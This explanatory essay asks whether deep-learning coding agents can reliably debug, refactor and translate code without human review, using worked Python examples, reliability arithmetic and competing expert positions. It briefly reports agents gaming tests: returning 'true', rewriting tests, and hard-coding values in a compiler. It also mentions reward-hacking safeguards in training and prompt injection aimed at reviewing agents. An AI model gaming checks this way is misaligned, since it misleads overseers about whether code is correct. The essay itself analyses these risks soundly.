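# Can deep learning reliably automate debugging, refactoring and code translation?

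## The three tasks, how coding agents do them, and what "reliable" means

Debugging, refactoring and code translation all involve working on existing programs. Debugging means finding and removing a fault, refactoring means reorganising a program's internals without changing its behaviour, and code translation means rewriting a program in another programming language. For decades people did most of this by hand. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, has changed that through one kind of network, the large language model (LLM). An LLM first learns to predict text, including program code, and then learns to carry out tasks through further training.

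MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025), a summary of a survey by Alex Gu, Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues, contrasts the student exercise of writing one small function with professional programming, which includes everyday refactors, migrating millions of lines from COBOL to Java, and finding bugs that appear only when several processes run at once. Gu hopes AI will take over the drudgery "without introducing hidden failures". Much of the dispute about these systems is over whether they can meet that condition.

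### One small function, three tasks

A function that decides whether a year is a leap year is enough to show two of the tasks. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, use the same function as the running example of their review of how language models judge program output. A year is a leap year if it divides by 4, except that years dividing by 100 are not, except that years dividing by 400 are. Here is a faulty version in the language Python, where `%` gives the remainder of a division:

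```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

A user complains that the program treats 1900 as a leap year. Two repairs would end the complaint:

```python
# Fix A
def is_leap_year(year):
    if year == 1900:
        return False
    return year % 4 == 0

# Fix B
def is_leap_year(year):
    if year % 400 == 0:
        return True
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return False
    return year % 4 == 0
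```

Fix A still gives the wrong result for 2100. Debugging succeeds when it removes the fault for every input it affected and doesn't break anything that worked before. Programmers call that kind of breakage a regression.

Someone may now prefer to write Fix B in one line:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

This is a refactoring. *Definition Of Refactoring* (Fowler, 2004) gives the standard account of a refactoring as a change to a program's internal structure that makes it easier to understand and modify "without changing its observable behavior". A refactoring must therefore keep the behaviour the same wherever users can tell the difference (behaviour preservation) and improve the structure. Running the program helps check the behaviour but not whether the structure has improved, and two good programmers could disagree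 about whether one dense line improves on three plain ones.

For translation a different function is more instructive. This one gives the century of a year, in Python and then in Java:

```python
def century(year):
    return (year - 1) // 100 + 1
```

```java
static int century(int year) {
    return (year - 1) / 100 + 1;
}
```

The Java looks like a faithful copy of the Python, but the two agree only from year 1 onwards. For year 0, which astronomers use for 1 BC, Python returns 0 and Java returns 1, because Python's whole-number division rounds down and Java's rounds towards zero. This difference doesn't matter in a payroll system, but it might in a museum catalogue. A translation succeeds when the new program does what the old one did, often including its mistakes, since other programs may depend on them.

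### Tests, oracles and false passes

Programmers check changes mainly by running tests. Mughal and Bilal divide a test into an input, the program, the output, and a test oracle, which decides whether the output is right. For `is_leap_year(1900)`, the calendar rule can serve as the oracle. For most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes too much work. A project's test suite is the set of tests it runs automatically on each change.

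In refactoring and translation, the old program can act as the oracle. A tester can run both versions on the same inputs and treat any disagreement as suspect. In debugging, the old program can't be the oracle, at least for the faulty behaviour, so the oracle has to come from a specification (a statement of what the program must do), a bug report or a person. Mughal and Bilal point out that an oracle drawn from existing code accepts whatever the code does now, so it catches later changes but misses existing bugs. Tests that a language model writes can have the same defect. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites experiments in which tests generated from faulty code inherited its faults, and the share of faults they detected fell from 25% to about 14%.

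Fix A passes any test suite in which 1900 is the only tricky year. This makes it a false pass, meaning a change that its automatic checks accept even though it is wrong or incomplete. Researchers on automated repair call a patch (a proposed edit) "plausible" if it passes every test, whether or not it is correct.

A failed test shows that a patch is wrong, but a pass shows only that the patch works on the inputs tested. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) applies this observation, originally Edsger Dijkstra's, to comparing two repair techniques. If the techniques would tie when every patch of unknown status is counted as wrong, further testing cannot show which is better, because tests can only prove patches wrong. In one such comparison, three test campaigns used 34.7 hours of computing without settling the question, and a 0.8-hour re-run of the developers' own fix settled it. Recorded failures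 can also be wrong. In an archive of patches from an older repair model, Nafis found that 10.7% of exact copies of the developers' fix, which have to pass, were recorded as failures because of errors in the test machinery.

A patch that passes its tests can still be wrong. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) examined 50 test-passing patches from each of two repair agents. For one agent, 43 behaved as the developers' patch did, and for the other, 45 did. The rest missed part of what the developers intended. These samples are small, and sometimes even a careful reader cannot tell whether a patch is correct, because a difference from the reference fix is only an error if somebody can say what the program should have done. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports on an audit of 877 test-passing patches in which newly generated tests flagged 260 for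 behaving differently from the reference fix. The auditors examined 77 of the flagged patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

Some false passes involve properties that ordinary tests don't check, such as security. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers patches that pass all functional tests but leave a vulnerability unfixed or add one.

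### How a coding agent works

On most projects, an author submits a change as a pull request (PR). Automatic checks run on it, a colleague reads it, and someone with the authority to do so merges it into the main version of the codebase. Monperrus's *The End of Code Review* traces the reading step back to the formal inspections that Fagan described at IBM in 1976. Code review has since become lighter, and usually one or two people comment on a small change.

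A coding agent can now do the author's work. It is an LLM running in a loop that lets it read and edit files, run commands and tests, and react to the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in OpenAI's agent, Codex. An ordinary program assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model replies with a message and no tool request.

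Given the complaint about 1900, an agent might run the test suite and find that every test passes. It might then find and read the function, write a test for 1900, confirm that it fails, edit the function, and run all the tests again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes much the same sequence for a request to fix failing tests, and adds that a refactor may need much more checking than a bug fix. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about coding agents, calls them "brute force tools for finding solutions to coding problems". Tests supply the clear goal and the way of measuring progress that he says agents need.

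Two features of the loop affect how far users can trust it. First, unless someone has built in a further check, the loop stops when the model produces a closing message, whether or not the job is done. Second, the prompt grows with every step, but the model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. Codex and Claude Code therefore replace a long history with a summary when space runs short, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a session may get lost. For example, the summary could leave out an instruction not to change a certain file.

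Coding agents get much of their skill at this work from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the better-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The method suits code because a computer can do the scoring. *CodeMidas* (2026) traces it to CodeRL, a 2022 system that learned partly from test results. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a recent version in which the agent works on a reported issue inside a running copy of the project. The compiler and the tests determine the reward, with no human labeling. Each training batch holds 16 prompts with 64 attempts at each.

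Such a reward is only as good as the tests behind it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes precautions against weak tests. Each training task needed tests that failed before the reference change and passed after it ("fail-to-pass"), and tests that caught damage to what already worked ("pass-to-pass"). An AI judge then tried to write incomplete or wrong solutions that the tests would accept, and Reflection discarded tasks that failed validation. During training, it ran each submitted patch in a separate environment to keep the agent from tampering with the grading, and had another model check passing solutions for gaming. Solutions that this model classed as successful hacks earned no reward. The extent of these precautions suggests how strongly training can push an agent to exploit weak tests. Wherever the tests cannot distinguish Fix A from Fix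 B, both earn the same reward, so training does not favor the real repair.

### Four claims that people run together

Someone who reports that an agent "works" may be making any of at least four different claims. Suppose an agent is translating a company's payroll routines from COBOL to Java.

An agent is capable of such a translation if it can do it sometimes, so one success is enough to show capability. It is reliable if it succeeds nearly every time on routines of the usual kind, with instructions in ordinary wording. Correctness is a property of a particular program, not of the agent. Here, the Java routine is correct if it computes the same pay as the COBOL routine for every possible employee record. Safety without review depends on the agent, the tests, the backups and the harm a payroll mistake would do. The company has it if changes can go live without anyone reading them and cause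 no unacceptable harm.

Reliability and safety don't always go together. An agent that gets 99 routines in 100 right is reliable by most standards, but it is still unsafe to leave alone if its one mistake wipes the pension records. An agent that fails half the time may be quite safe if a dependable check rejects every failure before it reaches anyone.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines pass@k as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k as the chance that all k succeed. An agent with a 75% success rate has a pass@3 of about 98% but a pass^3 of about 42%, which shows how wide the gap between capability and reliability can be. Pass@k is the relevant measure when a programmer can pick out the good attempt, and pass^k is the relevant one when an unattended system acts on every attempt.

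Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability separately from success rate. They ran each task five times and checked, among other things, whether the agent behaved the same way each time, whether it still succeeded when the instructions were reworded, and whether its stated confidence matched its results. They score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds on half its runs scores 0. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, accuracy rose a good deal but overall reliability improved only slightly. The tasks were general research and customer service, so this result applies to code only by analogy, and newer models have appeared since. Their distinction between assisting a person and working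 unsupervised applies to code more easily. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its output before it takes effect, and yet be unacceptable when it runs unsupervised.

### What repetition does to a small error rate

Small error rates add up over the hundreds of changes made to a codebase. If each change is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance that all N changes are right is (1 − ε)^N. At 99% success per change, the chance that 100 changes are all right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the same formula for chains of reasoning steps, with e^(−εN) as an upper bound.

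| Success per change | Expected wrong changes in 100 | Chance that all 100 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

The formula applies to human programmers as well. It also assumes that errors are independent, but real errors tend to cluster, since an agent that misreads a convention of the codebase may misread it in twenty places. Clustering raises the chance of a perfect run of 100 changes above 37%, and it makes the bad runs worse.

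A per-step error rate can also be lowered. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, start from the same arithmetic, under which a 1% error rate should make a long task fail after about a hundred steps. They had models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and the system made more than a million moves without a mistake. At each move they drew repeated answers until one answer led every other by k votes. If there is only one possible wrong answer and the right answer comes up with probability p, the right answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). With p at 99% and a lead of three votes, the error rate drops from one in a hundred to about one in a million.

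Voting is less suited to software. Two answers to a Hanoi move can be compared directly, but two correct patches seldom look alike, so counting votes requires judging whether programs behave the same. Voting also works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, so it fails when most attempts misread the requirement in the same way.

### Silent failures, and why no tool catches them all

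How much harm an error does depends heavily on whether anyone notices it. One agent might get 10% of its changes wrong but have checks that catch 99% of the bad ones, after which it tries again. Another might get only 1% wrong but have checks that catch none of them. About one in 900 of the first agent's merged changes is wrong, so a run of 100 merged changes has about an 89% chance of being entirely right. For the second agent, that chance is about 37%, even though it makes fewer errors to begin with.

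When someone detects a failure, they have to retry the task or spend an hour fixing it, but an undetected failure stays in the program and later changes build on it. Tests then generated from the code may record the mistake as the expected behaviour. The mistake may be hard to undo by the time someone finds it. Claude Code can restore files it has edited, but Anthropic notes that this does not cover actions on databases or other remote systems.

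No tool can determine, for every program, whether a new version ever behaves differently from the old one. This follows from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation, which proved that no general procedure can decide a question about what programs do, rather than how they are written, unless the answer is the same for every program.

The leap-year function shows why. For any program P, we can write a new version of `is_leap_year` that first runs P, ignores the result, and then answers correctly. The new version gives the same answers as the old one if P finishes, but never answers if P runs forever. So a tool that could always tell whether the two versions behave alike could also always tell whether P finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

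Human reviewers have no general method either. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all cases, but particular cases can still be decided, many of them easily. For example, a reviewer can see from the code that Fix B and its one-line rewrite use only the year's remainders on division by 4, 100 and 400, so their answers repeat every 400 years. If the two agree on 400 consecutive years, they agree on every year. The runs would not be enough without reading the code, because a version with a special case for the year 9999 could pass the same 400 runs and still be wrong. Formal verification turns arguments of this kind into proofs that a machine checks, usually with extra information that the programmer or the agent writes alongside the code. Other tools look for differences automatically and report "unknown" when they cannot determine whether there are any.

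## The main positions on letting agents work without human review

No method finds every difference between an old program and a new one, so a company that merges an agent's changes has to decide which checks are enough. For decades, one of those checks was review by a colleague. Some companies now use agents for that review too. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

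People who have written about how much agents should do without human review hold four main positions. Some think that agents and automatic checks can take over routine review. Others accept agents as authors but want a person who understands each change to take responsibility for it. Several researchers in formal verification trust neither tests nor reviewers and want formal proof. Some sceptics think that agents still lack abilities the work requires, such as working out what an unclear request means. A few of the people below hold more than one of these positions.

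### Agents and automatic checks can replace routine review

Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, makes the fullest case for letting agents work without human review in *The End of Code Review*, published in June 2026. He ran no new experiments, but uses earlier studies to argue that agents can meet every goal of review more cheaply than people can, that human review of agents' code is a dead end, and that reviewing routine changes by hand now costs more than it is worth.

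Monperrus starts from the reasons teams review code. Bacchelli and Bird, who studied review at Microsoft in 2013, listed four: finding defects, keeping to a common style, passing on knowledge, and keeping the team aware of how the codebase is changing. He adds security. On defects, he argues that people catch surface problems but often miss deep errors of logic, whereas an agent can follow data through the whole program, consult the history of every function the change touches, write a fix and run the tests, with the same scrutiny at any hour. On style, automatic tools have long handled spacing and syntax, and agents extend this to naming and idiom. On security, he concedes that an early version of GitHub's assistant Copilot often wrote vulnerable code, but thinks that agents set to look for vulnerabilities cover the known kinds more systematically than a busy developer does. Agents can also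 write explanations and update the documentation at each merge, which he considers a better way to spread knowledge than a colleague's hurried comments.

He admits that teams may lose the informal conversations that spread unwritten knowledge, and he suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace them. He makes no separate argument about team awareness.

His second claim concerns the arrangement most companies try first, in which agents write the code and people review it. He thinks it feels safe but isn't. An agent can produce hundreds of lines that look right and pass the tests but contain a subtle error. Such an error is hard to find by reading code on a screen, so the reviewer approves the change. The arrangement also doesn't scale. Suppose ten programmers can each review five changes a day carefully, and their agents produce 80. The queue grows by 30 changes a day, and to keep up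 the team would have to spend 37.5% less time on each one. The number of changes can grow much faster in practice. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) reports that changes entering Anthropic's main codebase rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September.

The third claim is about costs and benefits. Monperrus cites figures of 10–15% of working hours spent on review at large organisations, and waits that often exceed a day. An inequality that isn't in his paper makes the argument easier to examine. Reading a change is worth the trouble when

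p × h × L > c

where p is the chance that the change still contains a harmful mistake after the automatic checks, h is the chance that a reader would catch it, L is the loss if the mistake goes live, and c is the cost of reading, including the delay. If p is 1%, h is 30% and c is $50, reading pays only when the mistake would cost more than about $16,700. Monperrus's view is that p keeps falling as agents improve while c stays where it is, so that for most changes reading has already stopped paying.

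He keeps human approval for changes with a very large L: high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. He considers agent sign-off sufficient for the rest. He lists bug fixes and refactors among these, but not code translation.

He proposes replacing the colleague with several independent reviewing agents, possibly based on different models, which must agree before a change goes in and can abstain when unsure. This is his answer to the objection that a single model may miss a defect and approve the change without any sign of doubt. A model may also overlook the kind of vulnerability it tends to write, so he would use models that specialise in security for security sign-off. Another objection is that someone could hide an instruction in a comment or variable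 name telling the reviewing agent to approve the change. He grants that no complete defence against this exists.

### Teams that have stopped reading the code

Some teams have gone further than Monperrus recommends. Programmers call such a team a software factory, or a "dark factory" after plants where robots work with the lights off. StrongDM, a security software company, started a three-person one in July 2025. Its rules forbid people from writing or reviewing the code, according to McCarthy (2026) in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*.

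McCarthy's first premise is that in late 2024, with a new version of Anthropic's Claude, long agent runs began to "compound correctness rather than error". Before then, he says, an agent left to work on a program for long enough would pile up errors until the program collapsed. His second premise is that ordinary tests can't control such an agent. StrongDM's agents learned to pass narrow tests with code that just returned "true", and an agent that can edit the tests can also rewrite them to suit the code. The team therefore wrote "scenarios", which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. A language model judges the results. The team's measure, "satisfaction", is the share of all observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

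To run scenarios in large numbers, the StrongDM team had agents build working imitations of outside services such as Slack, Jira and Google Docs. Agents could misread a service's documentation and build an imitation that behaved differently. Willison (2026) reports in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that the team therefore required each imitation to work with popular client libraries that other programmers had written for the real service. This gave the team a check that its own agents had not produced. StrongDM can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these imitations, including failures that would be dangerous to try on a live system.

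This is a more serious answer to false passes than a larger test suite, but an average can hide severe failures. A satisfaction of 99.9% over 10,000 runs would still mean ten failed runs. Clumsy messages would do little harm, but StrongDM's software manages who may use which systems, so one of the ten might let a stranger in. Willison calls security software the last thing he would expect anyone to build this way. He also doubts the economics, because McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on running models, which Willison puts at about $20,000 a month.

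A team at OpenAI defends merging without human review on different grounds. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product of about a million lines of code, all written by the company's agent Codex over five months. Three engineers, later seven, directed the work, which took roughly 1,500 pull requests. People may review these but don't have to, and other agents do almost all the reviewing. The podcast Latent Space sums up the project as "0% human review" in *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*.

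Lopopolo argues that when agents produce changes much faster than people can read them, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He doesn't argue that agents find everything a person would. He says the same policy would be irresponsible in a team with low output, and he warns others not to expect his results without a similar investment in tools and rules. The argument works for mistakes that somebody notices. If an internal tool with a few hundred users crashes, people soon complain and an agent can fix it within the hour, but a payroll program that underpays some people by a few pence might go unnoticed for years.

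Individual programmers also let agents work without review. Bronsdon (2026) opens *My Robot Army* with "I don't read code anymore" and advises others to stop too, unless they work on critical or life-threatening systems.

All of these cases depend on which harmful mistakes remain after the agents' checks, and on how many of them a human reviewer would have caught. Monperrus relies on existing studies for both, but a longer version of his paper lists comparing agents with human reviewers on changes with known defects as future research. Without that comparison, he writes, claims about which is better rest on "proxy evidence".

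### A person who understands the change must answer for it

People trust their colleagues' code despite its mistakes, partly because there is somebody to blame, Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic AI Software Engineer*. The person who wrote a change can explain it later and fix it if it fails, and their reputation affects how readily others accept their next change. The researchers acknowledge that this accountability is imperfect, since programmers leave. But an agent provides even less of it, so they think its code needs at least as much assurance as a colleague's, and probably more.

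They describe several ways of providing it. An agent can generate tests whose expected results come from the written request rather than from its own code. It can state what each function is supposed to do, so that a developer can judge the change against that purpose. It can also supply a machine-checked proof. In the future they imagine, one general agent does most of the work and human developers vet the results "wherever needed", a phrase loose enough that Monperrus could accept it. *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (2026), the version they published in April, adds that developers' distrust holds these systems back, not managers' reluctance.

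Companies that sell coding agents often set a stricter rule. GitHub tells developers that they are responsible for any code they commit, whoever or whatever wrote it, and for understanding what it does. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends that agents review every pull request, but it also requires approval from a person who owns that part of the code, who decides whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable.

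One argument for such rules is legal. If one person wrote the faulty line and another approved it, a court or regulator can start with them. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's ban on human review reverses the usual way of assigning responsibility, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) argues that without clear limits and ways of holding someone to account, failures may be hard to trace or to attribute to anyone. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) gives an example from the security company Endor Labs, in which one agent adds an outside library, another builds on it, and a third deploys the result before any person understands what has entered the system.

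Another practical argument, which would hold even if the law were settled, is that somebody has to repair a program when it fails, often in a hurry. AAIF quotes Austin Brown, an engineer at A Place for Mom, whose team merged 2,822 agent-assisted pull requests in ten months. Brown uses the term "comprehension debt" for what happens when an engineer ships in two hours what used to take two days, and then may not understand it well enough to debug it in the middle of the night. In the survey that Kerner reports, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

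Monperrus replies to the legal argument that software companies already let automatic tools block releases, with no named person responsible for each verdict. He would govern agent review in the same way. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because those tools mostly stop bad changes, while under his proposal the agents would also approve good ones, which until now a person has usually done. He also argues that ethical questions, such as whether a new feature invades users' privacy, belong in planning and in monitoring after release, because someone reading a list of changed lines is unlikely to spot them. That seems right for a new feature, but less so for a small change to an existing one, which may never go through a planning meeting.

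The Claude Code team at Anthropic takes a position in between. Osmani, Lunt and Wang describe a classifier that estimates the risk of each pull request and then requires approval from zero, one or two people. Changes to certain parts of the code always need a person. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one human involved, who may be the author. Whoever lands a change owns it. *Human Judgment Doesn't Leave the Software Factory, It Relocates* (Osmani, 2026) likewise describes a factory "that still has an owner". However, InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody holds a complete mental picture of the codebase.

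It is thus easy to keep an owner for code that nobody reads, but harder to keep someone who understands it, and GitHub's rule requires both. An owner who has never read the change is enough if responsibility only has to give someone a reason to be careful and give the injured party someone to sue, but not if it includes being able to explain and repair the program, unless agents can do that too. The position therefore depends on whether teams whose members understand each change have fewer serious failures, or recover from them faster, than teams whose members own changes they haven't read, and a company could make that comparison.

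### Code that nobody reads needs proof

Leonardo de Moura, who created the programming language and proof checker Lean, agrees that people will stop reading AI-written code carefully, but he doesn't think tests can replace that reading. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) begins with Heartbleed, a mistake in the encryption library OpenSSL that survived two years of code review and exposed the private data of millions of people. One person made that mistake in one library. Agents now write code far faster and in every kind of program, while the defences against mistakes are the same ones that failed to catch Heartbleed.

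His next premise is that a test can only check the inputs and properties that somebody thought of. He imagines an agent that rewrites an encryption library so that it passes every test but runs slightly faster or slower depending on the secret key. A much smaller function shows the same kind of fault. This one checks an access code:

```python
def same_code(secret, guess):
    for a, b in zip(secret, guess):
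        if a != b:
            return False
    return len(secret) == len(guess)
```

The function returns the right answer for every pair of codes, so tests that check only its answers will always pass. But it stops at the first wrong character, so the time it takes reveals how many characters at the start of the guess are correct. An attacker who can measure that time precisely can find a six-digit code in at most 60 guesses, ten for each digit, while blind guessing could take a million.

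De Moura also thinks that tests lose value once something is trying to pass them. He points to a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with a team of agents in two weeks for less than $20,000. He says it contains hard-coded values that serve only to satisfy its test suite. He grants that randomised tests would probably have caught this. But a strong enough system can fit itself to any fixed way of testing, and an attacker can study the tests and plant a mistake that avoids them. StrongDM's hidden scenarios make this harder, but they cover only a limited number of cases.

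A proof that code is correct covers every input, and the agent that writes it doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a small program checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. De Moura describes this checker as a few thousand lines long. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs an unusually good job for language models, since the checker rejects any invented step and the agent can try again. He would rather have an agent prove its code correct than have people review it. If an agent could do this, he would prefer its code to handwritten code and see no more need to read it than to read the machine code a compiler produces.

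The old objection to proving software correct was that it cost too much. Kleppmann's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which other researchers had proved correct by 2009. The proof took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, for a program of 8,700 lines of C. Companies put up with bugs in most software because the bugs cost them less than a proof would. Kleppmann expects agents to change this by making proofs cheaper than the bugs. De Moura cites an early sign of this, an experiment in which Claude rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved, with little human guidance, that decompressing any compressed data under a gigabyte returns the original.

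Someone still has to say what the program should do. In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, uses the term "vericoding" for a division of labour in which a person writes the formal specification, an AI system writes both the program and the proof, and a small checker confirms that they match. De Moura expects specification to become the main work of software engineers. As a shortcut, he suggests writing a slow program that is obviously right and having the agent prove that a faster one behaves identically. This suits refactoring and translation especially well, because the old program already exists. The three-line leap-year function could serve as the specification for the one-line version.

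Kleppmann acknowledges that a proof shows only that the program has the stated properties, and somebody still has to know that these are the properties people wanted. The access-code function can be proved to give the right answers. It fails only a proof about its timing, which someone has to think to ask for. A round-trip theorem like the one for zlib is also not enough on its own, since a "compressor" that leaves every file unchanged would satisfy it. De Moura answers that attempting a proof exposes hidden assumptions. That helps with assumptions that contradict each other or the code, but it can't reveal a requirement that nobody has mentioned.

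De Moura has a stake in the adoption of Lean, but his main demand, that the checker be open and independent of the company selling the AI, would also suit rival tools. The position holds only if, for ordinary business software as well as for compression and encryption, people can specify most of what matters and agents can produce the proofs, and redo them after each change, for less than the mistakes would cost.

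### The agents still lack judgement that the work requires

The three positions so far mostly suppose that someone knows what the program should do. Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*, the full version of the MIT-led survey, that working this out is often the hard part. A request in English leaves out many decisions that the code has to settle. A human programmer makes those decisions or asks about them, but when a model writes the program, they end up buried in the code, and a longer program contains more of them.

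One of their examples comes from astropy, a Python library for astronomers. A user asked for support for a new file format. Programmers on such a project assume that this means both reading and writing files, though the request didn't say so. The models they discuss implemented only reading. Companies have many such unwritten expectations, from house style to legal compliance. They also make trade-offs, such as between speed and readability, that depend on plans not found in the code.

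Good programmers ask when they are in doubt, but Gu and colleagues found that models rarely did. They don't want an agent to ask about everything. If someone orders a website for an academic, the agent can assume it should list publications, but it should check whether to show the person's university grades. Gu told MIT that he would also like models to mark the parts of their code they are unsure of, so that developers know what to check more carefully.

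The argument about design concerns long-term consequences. For example, a restaurant's database could store customer reviews in a separate table or in a few extra fields in the customer table. Both work today, but the better choice depends on what the owner will want in three years, and a bad one forces programmers to copy code or restructure it later. In March 2025, Gu and colleagues believed that language models could not plan at this level, partly because training that rewards passing tests gives clumsy code the same reward as clean code if both pass. Refactoring is therefore hard to hand over entirely, since tests can't show how far an agent should go in merging similar pieces of code. Gu and colleagues also believed that large translations still needed substantial human oversight.

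The survey describes what models failed to do in early 2025. One gap it listed was that most AI coding systems didn't use programmers' tools, but tool use is now the basis of Codex and Claude Code. Other gaps on its list may have closed too, so the argument needs more recent evidence.

Sceptics have renewed the case against letting current agents work without human review. Horthy (2026), in *why software factories fail*, disputes the claim that models are good enough, code is free, and people are merely the bottleneck. According to AAIF, his company, HumanLayer, maintains that no dark factory will work until agents have much better ways of verifying software. *Harness Engineering*, a response to Lopopolo on Martin Fowler's website, argues that the rules and checks around an agent can capture only part of what an experienced developer knows. It adds that a good set of checks should direct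 people's attention to where it matters most, and need not aim to eliminate human involvement.

The programmer Blake Crosley replied to Monperrus in *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*. He accepts nearly all of Monperrus's argument about inspection. He runs a pipeline much like the one Monperrus proposes, with separate agents checking correctness, conventions and security, and says they catch real defects. He also agrees that a person who approves a change because it looks right and the tests pass is only signing off on it. But Monperrus reserves human judgement for exceptional changes, whereas Crosley thinks every substantial change raises the question of whether the specification itself is right, which an agent working to that specification is poorly placed to ask. In his experience, people's work moves from the end of the process to the beginning, where they decide what "correct"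 means, and they still have to answer for the result.

Monperrus allows for this objection by exempting changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given. His conclusion stands if such changes are rare, but if Crosley is right that they are the normal case, the exemption covers most of the work. On design, Monperrus replies that reviewers of single pull requests seldom catch architectural mistakes, so teams should deal with architecture in design documents and separate reviews. This is a fair point against relying on pull-request review, but people would still have to do the design.

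Lopopolo's team tries to write down its judgement. Automatic checks enforce a fixed structure on the codebase, and background agents look for code that departs from it and propose repairs. Before the team set this up, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code by hand. Lopopolo says nobody knows yet how coherent the design of a fully agent-written system will remain over years.

Better models can fix a lack of ability, but not a lack of information. For example, the Python and Java versions of the century function disagree about year 0, and if nobody has written down which answer a museum wants for its catalogue, no agent can deduce it from the code, however capable it is. It can notice that the versions differ, see that the difference might matter to a museum, and ask. How much work people can hand over also depends on the project. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) points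 out that a lone developer with no users has different problems from a team maintaining a ten-year-old application. To make their case about today's agents, the sceptics need to show how often a request lacks something important, and how often the agent guesses wrong without asking. Their claim about design will take longer to test, because it concerns codebases several years old and agents haven't been running any for that long.

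### Questions that divide the positions

- When people and agents check the same changes, which harmful mistakes does each miss, and how often do they miss the same ones?
- Can a team tell a routine change from a risky one before it merges?
- Do the mistakes that get through come to light soon enough for a cheap repair?
- Can someone who has not read a program take useful responsibility for it?
- For how much ordinary software can people write a specification worth proving?
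- Do agents recognise when they need to ask, and can they keep a large codebase in good order for years?

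## What test scores show, and what they leave out

Most published evidence on those questions begins with benchmarks, fixed collections of tasks that a computer can grade. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for work on existing programs, dates from 2023 and takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. In each case, a user reported an issue, a programmer wrote a pull request to address it, and the project merged the change. The agent being tested gets the text of the issue and a copy of the project from before the fix.

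OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading. Each task has fail-to-pass tests, which show whether the issue is gone, and pass-to-pass tests, which catch regressions. Reflection used the same two kinds of test in training. The agent can't see the tests, and it solves the task only if all of them pass. If the leap-year complaint were a task like this, the issue would be the user's report about 1900, the only fail-to-pass test might be for 1900, and the pass-to-pass tests might check 2023 and 2024. Both Fix A and Fix B would solve it.

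The original collection had vague descriptions, tests that rejected correct fixes, and tests that failed because of the computer they ran on. In 2024 OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers looking at each one. The 500 problems they kept became SWE-bench Verified, and for the next year and a half AI companies routinely quoted their scores on it when they released a model.

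Those scores rose quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, puts the best models of early 2025 at 40–52%. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, though it had risen only six points in the previous six months. Scores rose faster on SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with longer and more realistic tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on its 731 public tasks in eight months.

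For more recent models, the research group Epoch AI combines results from software benchmarks into an index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 167 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 164 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both companies have since released newer versions. The scores rank models against one another, but they aren't percentages, and a team can't use them to estimate how many of an agent's changes will be right.
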